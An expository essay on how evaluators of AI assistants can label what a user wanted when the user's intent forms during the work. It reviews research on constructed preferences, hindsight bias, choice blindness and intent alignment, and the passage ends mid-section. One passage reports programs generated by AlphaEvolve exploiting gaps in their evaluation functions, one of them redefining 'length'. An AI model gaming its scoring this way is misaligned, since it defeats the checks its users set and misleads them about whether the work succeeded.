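# Can a user's still-forming intent serve as ground truth in evaluation?

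## What is a still-forming intent, and what would make it ground truth?

People who build AI assistants evaluate them by comparing what an assistant produced with some record of what the user wanted. That record is easy to get for a request like converting a date or fixing a failing piece of code, because the user could have written it down beforehand. But people often ask for a speech, a logo or a holiday plan with only part of it decided, then decide the rest in reaction to what the assistant produces. To score that help, an evaluator has to say what the right result was, and there may not have been one when the user made the request.

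*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to help users work out what they want, describes a user whose intent is still forming. The user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, and the assistant writes a complete one in a neutral, formal tone. A few lines in, the user feels that it isn't right but can't say why, and suggests that maybe the tone should be unique. The assistant reasonably asks what type of unique tone, but the user doesn't know ("not sure, something different"). The next draft is too personal and emotional, and the toned-down version after that is too distant. After several more turns, the user realizes that they were after an essay that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

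Kim and colleagues invented this user to illustrate their argument, so the story isn't evidence of how often such things happen. The story is useful because we can see every step, including those we couldn't see in a real conversation.

### Conditions, and the gaps in them

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), which classifies the interactive AI systems in 198 research papers, uses an idea from the philosophy of mind to make the phrase "what the user wants" more precise. A desire or intention has conditions of satisfaction, which are what would have to be true for the desire to be fulfilled or the intention carried out. The paper defines an intent as the condition that a user's desire or intention places on the outcome. The essay, for example, has to be personal and about a hard lesson, and by the end of the story it also has to be restrained and revealing.

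This definition deliberately leaves out how firmly the user holds to a condition, so a passing wish for a warmer opening and a firm decision to have one count as the same intent. This helps an evaluator, who can check an essay against a condition but not against how strongly the user feels about it.

A still-forming intent is one with some conditions that the user has not yet settled but will settle during the work. Many requests leave out details for other reasons, and Ram and colleagues distinguish these cases by why the detail is missing.

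A detail is *underexpressed* when the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it. For example, the essay writer might know from the start that the hard lesson was losing a friend over an unpaid loan, but not have typed it. A detail is *underconstrained* when any reasonable choice would satisfy the user. Whether the essay has a title might be one such detail, if the writer doesn't care. A detail is *indeterminate* when the user has not settled it but still cares about the answer. When they saw alternatives, they would accept some and reject others, and would form the missing condition in the process. The essay's tone is indeterminate, at least on the most natural reading of the story.

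The differences matter because they change the answer key. The unpaid loan has a correct entry, which whoever writes the key has to get from the user. For the title, the entry should be "anything reasonable". The tone has no correct entry at the time of the request, but it has one later. An evaluator who mistakes the tone for an underexpressed detail will fault the assistant for not extracting an answer that the user could not have given. If the evaluator mistakes it for an underconstrained detail instead, the stiff, formal first draft will get full marks.

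The request looks the same in all three cases because it leaves out the title and the tone without indicating why. Ram and colleagues classify what a system's design presupposes about its users, rather than what users actually intended, because a paper describing a system can't show what was in a user's head. What the user says later doesn't always help either. "Not sure, something different" could come from someone with no tone in mind, or from someone who knows exactly what tone they want but can't describe it. Ram and colleagues treat the inarticulate user as a case of underexpression. Their example is a parent who knows just what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" but can't state the criteria. The boundary therefore depends on whether an unspoken preference already existed.

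Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes four levels of information need. They are a "visceral" need that the person may be unable to put into words, a conscious need, a formalized need, and the "compromised" question that the person puts to the library. Taylor thought it was a mistake to treat an inquiry and the relevance of its answers as single events, as most experimenters with retrieval systems did, because the need changes as information comes in. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks's *ASK for Information Retrieval* (1982) calls the inquirer's predicament an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which people notice that what they know is inadequate to their problem but generally cannot specify what would correct this.

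### What an evaluator needs from a label

Evaluators face this problem when they measure an assistant's helpfulness or its intent alignment. Helpfulness is the extent to which the assistant's work gives the user an outcome that meets their intent, so a lucky guess counts. An assistant is intent-aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed this definition of "aligned" in 2018 and used the name "intent alignment" for the property in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk.

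On this definition, an aligned assistant can be wrong about what someone wants. If it buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, because it believed they like apples, it was still trying to do what they wanted. The overly emotional second draft therefore counts against the assistant's helpfulness but is very little evidence about its alignment. Christiano also expected an aligned assistant to try to clarify what the person wants, while considering how annoying its questions are. He conceded that "what the person wants" is an even more troublesome part of the definition than "trying". The essay writer illustrates some of the trouble, because at the first turn they may not yet want any particular tone, although they will later.

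To judge either helpfulness or intent alignment, an evaluator needs to know what the user wanted. Helpfulness depends on this directly. The need is less direct for intent alignment, but without that knowledge it is hard to tell whether an assistant misread the user or disregarded them.

Ground truth is the label that an evaluator treats as correct and scores the system against. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, defines it as the value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled data, and notes that the term does not imply a match with the real-world value. An evaluator can therefore use any label as ground truth, including a bad one.

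Ground truth should at least be independent of the system under evaluation. The product of 17 and 23 is 391 whichever model the evaluator runs. But the tone the user wants for the essay may depend on the drafts the system produces. If the second draft had been dry and comic, the user might have ended up wanting that. Ram and colleagues write that when a system offers users a set of options to pick from, a different set "would have produced a different intent". If that is right, an evaluator who compares two assistants on the essay task may be grading them against different answer keys, each partly a product of the assistant's own drafts.

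The evaluator should also be able to measure the target more than once and get the same result, which is difficult when measuring changes the target. Metrologists call the quantity they intend to measure the measurand. JCGM's *2.3 measurand*, the entry for the term in the international vocabulary of metrology, warns that a measurement might change the thing under study, so that the quantity measured is no longer the quantity defined. The entry's remedy is to correct for the change. An engineer can calculate how much a voltmeter lowers a battery's voltage, but it is much less clear how to correct for asking the essay writer "do you want it more restrained?", because the question may have given them the idea.

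Finally, the label has to refer to a stated time. According to the metrologists' entry, specifying a measurand likewise requires describing the state of the thing that carries it. A steel rod is longer on a warm day than on a cold one, so "the length of the rod" has no single precise value. Someone measuring it can leave temperature out of the definition and accept more uncertainty, or define the quantity as the length at 20 °C and measure the temperature as well. "What the user wanted" is underdefined in the same way unless the label has a label time, the moment whose intent it is meant to describe. An essay writer's intent can also change much more than the rod's length does, even within ten minutes.

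*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree, and *validity* is how well a measurement captures what it is said to measure. A label can be reliable without being valid. For example, five annotators who read the essay request might all conclude that the user wants a formal tone, because essays are usually formal, and all be wrong about this user.

Validity is the harder of the two to establish, as Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. Many of the concepts people want to measure in generative AI are abstract, so they have no directly observable, universally agreed labels to check measurements against. Evaluators have to build a case from several kinds of evidence, such as whether a measurement looks reasonable on its face, agrees with other measurements of the same concept, and predicts what it should. For instance, if "restrained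 but revealing" is a valid label for the essay writer's intent, it should predict which of two fresh drafts they would pick. Wallach and colleagues add that a measurement well supported in one context may not be valid in another, and that labels in common use are not necessarily valid.

They also separate two arguments that evaluators often confuse. The conceptual argument is about which explicit definition to adopt for a vague idea, and the operational one is about whether the questionnaire or annotation guideline captures that definition. Choosing a label time belongs to the conceptual argument, so a better questionnaire won't settle whether the essay writer's wishes at the first turn or at the last should count.

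### One essay, four label times

An evaluator might take the label at any of four times: when the user makes the request, at some point during the work, when the user accepts a result, or some time afterwards. The essay example shows how much the choice matters. To illustrate the last time, suppose that a month later the writer rereads the accepted essay and wishes it revealed less. The table shows scores for three of the drafts, based on tone alone.

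| Label time | Condition on tone at that time | Formal first draft | Toned-down third draft | Accepted essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the request | None yet | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| During the work, just after the second draft | Unlike the first draft, less emotional than the second | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| At acceptance | Restrained but personally revealing | Fails | Fails | Passes |
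| A month later | Restrained, and less revealing | Fails | Fails | Fails |

No two rows agree, and nobody has made a mistake in filling them in. Each is a true description of the same person at a different moment. (That the rows get steadily stricter is an accident of the story. A user might just as well come back to the first draft and decide that it was fine.)

The passes in the top row are somewhat suspect. All three drafts pass because the condition is empty and so excludes nothing. This assumes the writer would have accepted any tone, and they plainly wouldn't have. Leaving tone unscored at the time of the request would be more honest, but the evaluator would then have nothing to report about tone, which turned out to be what the conversation was about.

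The second row is odd in a different way. Judged by what the user had said and felt so far, the third draft was a success, because they had found the second too much and the assistant gave them less. One turn later, the same user turned it down. An evaluator should probably use this row to judge whether the assistant responded well to the information it had. To judge whether the user got a good essay, they should use the row for acceptance, though this means failing the first draft for missing a condition that, as far as anyone can tell, the user did not yet hold. The bottom row suits a question about lasting benefit, but it also reflects a month of other influences on the writer. I can't see a neutral choice among these, and every score depends on one of them even if the evaluator doesn't name the label time.

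To fill in any row, the evaluator has to find out what the condition was, and four methods are in use. The first is retrospective self-report, in which the user says after the work is over what they wanted or how well they got it. The second is think-aloud, in which the user voices their thoughts while reading the drafts and typing the replies. The third is to have outside annotators, human or machine, judge from the transcript what the user was after. The fourth is to infer the intent from behaviour, such as which draft the essay writer copied out, which sentences they rewrote, and when they stopped asking for changes.

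Retrospective self-report and think-aloud produce first-party labels, which come from the user. Annotation produces third-party labels, which come from another person or a model working from the record of the conversation. Inference from behaviour also produces third-party labels because, although the behaviour is the user's own, somebody else has to interpret it. For example, the essay writer who stopped after the ninth draft may have found the tone they wanted, or may have had a deadline.

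## Is there anything to label before the intent has formed?

At the first turn, the essay writer could not have said that they wanted something restrained but revealing. An evaluator who records this as what they wanted all along assumes that the preference already existed. Psychologists and economists have argued about this assumption for half a century, mostly in studies of gambles and consumer goods. Some hold that people construct many of their preferences when asked for them, while others hold that people have stable tastes and discover them through experience. The label existed at the time of the request if the writer later discovered their preference for restraint, but not if they constructed it.

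### Preferences built on request

The classic evidence for construction comes from an experiment with bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of imaginary bets with roughly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

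Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it than for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had picked the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little, so the $16 prize raises the price they set. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

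Random slips can't explain this, because the opposite reversal was rare. Some people also didn't regard the inconsistency as a mistake. In a version with real payoffs, the experimenter interviewed 11 students who had reversed and pressed them to make their answers consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how someone could use their answers to drain their points. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

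Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then ran the game in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players staked their own money. When choosing between favourable bets, the players picked the safer one 229 times, but in 185 of those cases (81%) they later priced the long shot higher.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, concluded from this and later work that people often construct their preferences while answering. He applied this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, so it may not hold for routine choices. In one study he reviews, 67% of respondents who had to choose between two road-safety plans took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two plans equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% of them would have chosen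 the plan that saved more lives. An evaluator who has users choose between two drafts might likewise get different labels from one who has them rate each draft separately.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked everyone the same question but varied a number they saw first. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. For a cordless keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The students seem to have known which product they preferred without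 knowing how much either was worth to them.

The students may have been unsure how much they would use a keyboard, so Ariely and colleagues turned to an experience that people could sample in full before pricing it, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. After hearing it for 30 seconds, some participants said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine trials, they all then named the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of various lengths. Participants who had been asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, while those asked about 50 cents wanted 60, and the gap did not close over the trials. In another experiment, participants answered three such questions in turn, and the first had the most influence.

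The starting number affected the prices 90 students gave for the sound, but not how they ranked it among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or spilling ice cream. The effect may also be smaller than these results suggest, since Maniadis, Tufano and List reran the sound experiment and found a weaker one (*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, 2014).

### Preferences found by experience

The economist Charles Plott proposed the rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people may not know their own tastes until they have tried things, so their early inconsistency comes from inexperience. Consistent with this, Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in market settings by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ferreira and Gravel,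 in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence for the hypothesis mixed, though they cite several experiments in which choices became more rational with experience.

However, consistency is weak evidence that a taste already existed. Someone with no underlying preference would also learn to be consistent under harsh penalties. Ariely and colleagues similarly argue that people who remember their earlier choices and stick to them will seem to have firm preferences, even if the first choice was arbitrary.

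Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, built the hypothesis into an online game to see what it would imply. They assigned each of 646 participants fixed values for a set of fictional fruits, but showed them only rough guesses at those values. Participants learned a fruit's true value by buying it. Their choices reversed mainly in the early rounds and then settled, yet they never learned some of the values, especially for fruits whose starting guesses were low. The game shows that even if tastes exist in advance, people can settle into stable choices without discovering all of them. Similarly, an essay writer who is content with the ninth draft may never have seen the tone they would have liked best. The game can't show that real tastes do exist in advance, because the experimenters supplied the values.

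Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, defended what he called inherent preferences. He accepted that people often construct their preferences, but argued that much of the evidence for this reflects their difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is available. He thought inherent preferences have the most influence when people experience the thing itself. Sleeping on a pillow should reveal more than reading "medium" on the packet. If he is right, the essay writer's reaction to a draft is better evidence of what they want than their answer to "what type of unique tone?".

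One reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), objects that "inherent" is unclear and that stable preferences are compatible with construction. Someone might construct the same preference every time because the materials and the setting stay the same. It also argues that construction can influence the experience as well as the prediction, so sleeping on the pillow isn't a clean test of inherent preference either. Another commentary, *The Synthesis of Preference*, is more sympathetic. It agrees that most research looks at immediate effects without checking whether they last, and suggests that more stable preferences may emerge during or after the experience.

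If the essay writer had an inherent taste for restraint, they should arrive at it whichever drafts they see first, provided they see enough of them. If they construct the taste as they read, the early drafts should have a lasting effect on it, as the starting numbers did on the price of the scream. An evaluator could test this by showing different opening drafts to randomly chosen groups of writers and comparing their final preferences, since the same writer can't start fresh a second time.

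The existing evidence suggests that each account is partly right. People's comparisons between similar things are often consistent, but the absolute values they state are easy to shift. So people have probably settled only part of what they want before anyone asks.

### Partial plans and mathematicians

People can have an intention before their preferences are settled. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are normally partial plans. For example, someone decides to visit a friend in Lyon in June and leaves the choice between train and plane for later. The decision already rules out accepting a job that would keep them elsewhere all June, and it means they have to work out how to get there. Leaving the rest open is sensible, because people have limited time to deliberate and will know more later. Likewise, the essay writer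 already intends at the first turn to get a personal essay about a hard lesson, and an evaluator can hold the assistant to that much.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how experts fill in such plans while working with an AI system. Eleven mathematicians, all faculty or senior researchers, spent three months using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, the code that scores each attempt. The mathematicians chose their own problems and created more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers recorded an onboarding session and a later interview with participants, and collected the experiment logs and the messages from a shared discussion channel. Two researchers independently coded the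 interviews and messages for recurring patterns.

One study uses the word "intentmaking" for the process of discovering, defining and refining a goal by interacting with a system. Most participants typed a brief description and expected to correct whatever came back. One deliberately spent little time thinking about what they wanted, because correcting the system's guess seemed easier. Participants rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. They often learned what their evaluation function had left out when a program exploited the gap. For example, one program created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant.

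In one exchange, a user's search had stalled because the scores gave it no direction. The user asked for a way to give partial credit, but warned that in this kind of problem a 99% solution is very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested heavily penalising whatever a solution missed, so that the search could explore while still favouring complete solutions.

These are good reasons to think that experts work out a *specification* by experiment, but weaker reasons to think that the goal itself was unformed. The user in that exchange knew that only a complete solution would do and was looking for a scoring rule that would lead the system to one. In earlier work with in-house experts, Bäuerle and colleagues had noticed that users typically started with a clear mathematical objective. And a mathematician who catches a program redefining "length" can call it cheating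 without forming a new preference. The study also has no separate record of what each participant wanted before starting, so we can't tell how much the goals changed.

In *Conversations in Space*, Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight heavy users of AI chat tools about their frustrations. Many lacked the vocabulary to say what they wanted until the session made them reflect. As with the essay writer's "not sure", they may not have had a preference yet, or they may have had one and lacked the words for it.

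### An intent as a set of completions

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Robert Aumann dropped this assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He thought it inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

Being undecided is different from being indifferent, and a small improvement to one option can show which applies. Suppose the writer can't choose between a wry draft and a sombre one. If they are indifferent, fixing a clumsy sentence in the wry draft should make them prefer it. If they notice the improvement and still can't choose, they haven't settled how to compare the two.

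We can represent a still-forming intent as a set of complete intents, just as we can represent undecided preferences as a set of complete preferences. A *completion* is any full list of conditions the user could still settle on, given what they have settled so far. The intent at time t is the set of completions open at t, written C(t). An output is determinately right at t if it satisfies every completion in C(t), and determinately wrong if it satisfies none. If it satisfies some but not others, it has no correct label yet.

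C(t) describes what the user has left open, which may be much less than what the evaluator doesn't know. The unpaid loan, for example, is in every completion, even if the evaluator has never heard of it.

Ariely and colleagues describe shoppers in similar terms. They imagine a buyer who would pay between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one, and who always values the rare wine more. She would buy the average bottle at $3 and refuse it at $40, but her preferences don't determine what she does at $25. If she buys it at $25, her ranges narrow, and from then on both wines must be worth at least that much to her. Comparisons like her ranking of the two wines stayed steady in the experiments.

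To apply this to the essay, suppose the writer could still settle on one of three tones at the time of the request: restrained, wry or openly emotional. The table shows four drafts the assistant might produce. The last is a single reply with three versions of the essay, one in each tone. Each middle column shows whether a writer who settled on that column's tone would accept the draft.

| Draft | Restrained | Wry | Openly emotional | Label at the request | Label once the writer rules out "openly emotional" |
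|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and impersonal | No | No | No | Wrong | Wrong |
| Openly emotional | No | No | Yes | None yet | Wrong |
| Understated, with a few dry jokes | Yes | Yes | No | None yet | Right |
| Three versions in one reply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Right |

The formal draft is wrong from the start, even though the writer has no particular tone in mind. Treating the condition as empty would mistakenly let that draft pass. The emotional draft becomes wrong only when the writer rules that tone out, so an evaluator who labels it by the writer's intent at the time of the request has no grounds for calling it a mistake.

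As long as the writer only narrows the set of completions, drafts labeled "right" or "wrong" keep their labels, and only unlabeled drafts can gain one. A draft that satisfies all three completions will satisfy whichever ones remain, and a draft that satisfies none of them will still satisfy none.

How much this resolves depends on what "could still settle on" means. If it means the tone the writer would in fact choose after trying everything, there is only one completion and every draft has a label from the start, as in the discovery account. If it includes any tone somebody could talk the writer into, the set is so large that almost no draft has a label. A workable reading lies somewhere in between, such as the tones the writer would accept on seeing them, without persuasion, though the boundary of that set is still vague.

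Tasks differ in how many of their possible outputs can be labelled right or wrong. For a date conversion or a fix for failing code, nearly all of them can. For a wedding speech or a holiday plan, many outputs can be labelled wrong, because they misname the groom or cost twice the budget, but few can be labelled right. For a company name or a first research question, most of the outputs that anyone would seriously consider can't be labelled yet. These are judgements about typical requests. If a couple have already agreed every detail of their holiday, nearly every plan for it can be labelled too.

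The treatment has some awkward consequences. The reply with three versions passes, but so would one with thirty, unless the conditions limit how much the user has to read. A draft that fits nineteen of twenty completions also gets the same label as a draft that fits only one. Weighting the completions by how likely the user is to settle on them would distinguish the two drafts, but the weights would be a forecast of what the user will want. People also sometimes change their minds about what they had settled. A writer who ruled out an emotional essay on Monday may want one on Tuesday, and then a label of "wrong" has to change after all.

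A more serious failure occurs when the set depends on what the user sees. Suppose the writer has never thought of writing the story as a letter to the friend they lost, and would have rejected the idea if asked. At the time of the request, no completion of their intent includes a letter, so a draft in that form is determinately wrong. The assistant writes it anyway, and after reading it the writer wants only that version. The evaluator could make the labels consistent again by defining the set relative to the drafts the writer has seen so far. But then the problem of comparing two assistants returns, because each would be scored against a different set.

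## Can users say afterwards what they wanted?

The easiest way to find out what the essay writer wanted is to ask them once the essay is finished. Evaluators do this with a rating scale at the end of the session, with an interview, or by replaying the conversation and pausing at certain turns to ask what the user had in mind. None of these methods interrupts the work, whereas asking during it may change what the user does next.

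Evaluators often mix questions about the past with questions about the present. The answer to "What tone did you want when you first asked?" depends on the user's memory, while "Are you happy with the essay?" is about their current opinion. "How well did the assistant understand what you wanted?" mixes the two. The essay writer might answer 5 out of 5 because they love the final draft, or 2 because they remember rejecting all the others. If the 5 reflects how the writer felt when they accepted the essay, an evaluator would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the assistant understood the request from the start.

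### Satisfaction now

Ratings are crude even as reports of what users think at the time. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings with what the same people said in an interview. Crowd workers chatted for 10 to 15 minutes, on any topic, with one of six language models, without learning which one it was. Another model then interviewed them about whether the first had understood their requests and met their needs, what they thought of it in general and how it could improve, and collected a rating from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues kept 1,206 sessions after filtering out poor-quality ones.

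The ratings averaged 4.58, but the interview answers were much less positive. A language model scored these answers as 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good), and people's general opinions averaged 1.97. People thought the models were better at understanding their needs (2.60) than at meeting them (2.29). The ratings correlated only weakly with the interview scores, and the two could rank the models differently. For example, Meta's Llama model had the highest average rating, 4.71, but the second-lowest score for general opinion.

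Liu and colleagues think the interviews come closer to what users really believe. That is plausible, but the study has no third measure to test it. Asking for improvements invites complaints, and a user who complains that the answers were too long may still be satisfied. Whichever method is more accurate, asking the same people about the same session in two ways, minutes apart, produced noticeably different labels.

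What people hear about a model beforehand may affect their ratings too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first read a page describing a model's abilities. A third of them read about the model they would use, a third (the "oversold" group) read about a stronger model from the same family, and a third (the "undersold" group) read about a weaker one. Everyone then used their model to imitate a target image, draft an outreach message for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

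In the first survey, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and the undersold group rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. Yet the description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used.

The quality of people's work also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Morabito and colleagues measured opinion on two scales, one for usefulness and ease of use and the other for intelligence. Work that was one standard deviation better was associated with a change in opinion of −0.01 standard deviations on the first scale and 0.11 on the second, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Changes in opinion were more strongly associated with whether the model had met the person's expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and how much their confidence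 in doing the tasks had grown (0.47 and 0.36).

There are two reasons to be careful with these results. In the paper's account of its procedure, the first survey came before the description. If so, the description couldn't have caused the initial gap. This may be an error in the write-up, since the rest of the paper assumes the opposite order and a gap that large would be unlikely by chance. The quality scores are also noisy. They came from GPT-5 and had a correlation of only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed no better with each other. That much noise could hide a modest link between quality and opinion.

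GPT-5 also scored everyone against the same rubric, so its scores couldn't account for whether an acronym was funny in the way its maker wanted. Someone who got exactly what they wanted could score badly and still reasonably think well of the model. The study therefore doesn't show that ratings are unrelated to intent, but it gives evaluators reason to suspect that ratings also reflect a model's reputation. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or measuring expectations alongside the rating. Ratings can also mislead when people think highly of conversations that weaken their own judgement.

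### Memory of an earlier intent

To label what they intended when they made the request, the essay writer has to remember what they wanted before seeing any drafts. The best-studied obstacle is hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they tend to misremember or misjudge what they thought or could have known before it.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Israeli students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible endings. One group estimated the probability of each ending from the account alone. Each of four other groups read the same account with a different ending added as the true one. In one version, students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it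 57%.

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, with 24 reported endings. For every ending, the students who believed it had happened judged it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending they believed also affected how relevant they found the story's details. Students who thought the British had won found it very relevant that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats, while students who thought the Gurkhas had won found this much less relevant.

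In a second experiment, students read an ending but had to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely than students who didn't know it did, which was not significantly less than the original 10.8. An evaluator who replays the first turn and asks the essay writer to forget how things turned out is asking for much the same thing.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success (a 2021 study that repeated the second experiment with 890 people) and two failures (from 2024 and 2025). Across the broader literature, *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found a moderate average shift of 0.39 standard deviations. The bias was no smaller in studies that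 tried to reduce it.

Students in those experiments judged what they would have thought, whereas *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested people's memory of what they had thought. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students in Israel estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trips, the experimenters unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates. If students had forgotten an answer, they were to give the one they would have given at the time. They then said which outcomes they thought had happened.

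About two weeks after first answering, 67% of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. The bias was much weaker for events students thought hadn't happened, with 57% showing it overall.

More recent experiments have found the same kind of memory error. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories shifted towards how well they then did. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* measured memory separately from other parts of the bias. After learning an outcome, participants judged it less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before, the reverse of the usual pattern. But they still remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome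 than they had been. So a user who says an outcome surprised them may still misremember what they expected.

All of this concerns forecasts and confidence, and wanting something is different from expecting it. Goethals and Reckman's *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973) comes closer. They asked high school students for their opinions on various issues, including busing pupils to racially integrate schools. Some days later, the students discussed busing in small groups, where a confederate of the experimenters argued persuasively against their view. Their opinions shifted, and they remembered their original answers as being close to their new opinions. Students who had no discussion remembered theirs fairly well.

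If the same thing happens with drafts, an essay writer who has come to want restraint will tend to remember wanting it, or something like it, from the start. A preference they constructed along the way would then look like one they discovered, so an evaluator can't use the writer's later account to decide whether the preference existed when they made the request.

The question itself can also mislead. "What tone did you want at first?" implies that the writer had a tone in mind, even if the right answer is "I hadn't decided". In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who label data for training AI often answer without holding any real opinion, or make one up on the spot. In two datasets, they found that inconsistency among annotators was systematic rather than random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's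 verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators were judging harm rather than recalling their own wishes, but offering "undecided" as an answer would at least avoid forcing users to invent a preference.

### Reasons and choices people never had

Interviewers often ask users why they rejected a draft, because the reason seems to reveal a condition the draft had to meet. If the essay writer says the second draft was too emotional, the evaluator can write down "less emotional" and score other drafts against it, but this only works if people know why they rejected a draft.

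Users may not be able to say afterwards what they wanted. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a demonstration of this from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and they instead pointed to differences between the stockings that didn't exist.

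Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that such results don't discredit verbal reports in general, because people can accurately report information they are attending to or attended to very recently. The stockings shoppers had probably never attended to the effect of position, so they could only guess when asked for a cause. By this reasoning, "What were you thinking when you read the second draft?" is a better question than "Why did you reject it?", and it is better to ask it soon. A wrong reason also doesn't imply a wrong preference. The essay writer might be quite sure that they dislike the second draft but blame its emotion when the trouble was its length. The evaluator can then trust the writer's verdict on that draft, but not the condition the writer derived from it.

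People can even defend choices they didn't make, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, participants chose between photographs of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and confidently explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

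Wu tested whether the same thing happens when people compare AI outputs. Fifty crowd workers each read 20 short conversations and picked the better of two AI responses to each. After some choices, Wu showed the worker the selected response by itself on a new page and asked them to justify choosing it. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected response instead. Workers explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

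One worker chose a response that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. The response swapped in for it called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

That worker was not typical, though. Language models sorted the 200 justifications by which response they seemed to describe, with some manual checks afterwards. Only 42 (21%) described the swapped response. Another 69 (34.5%) gave reasons that fitted the response the worker had originally chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. A further 71 were too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine workers who never objected to a swap later described the trick in a questionnaire. So the 91% undetected figure that Wu emphasizes counts everyone who didn't speak up, including people who seem to have remembered their original choice at some level.

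The workers also had little reason to care about these responses, and they couldn't see both versions when they justified their choice. The essay writer has spent half an hour on a story from their own life and would surely notice if handed the wrong essay, but they might not notice a small error in a summary of their request. An interviewer who opens with "So you were looking for something understated" may get agreement and reasons whether or not the writer was. The error may also persist. In later experiments that Wu cites, people's preferences shifted towards the faces the experimenters had falsely presented as their choices.

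### When a later report is better

Knowing how things turned out can also make a report more accurate. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to produce answers people prefer. People usually give this feedback right after reading an answer, when they can only guess what will happen if they follow it. If the answer makes them too optimistic, they will reward it for that.

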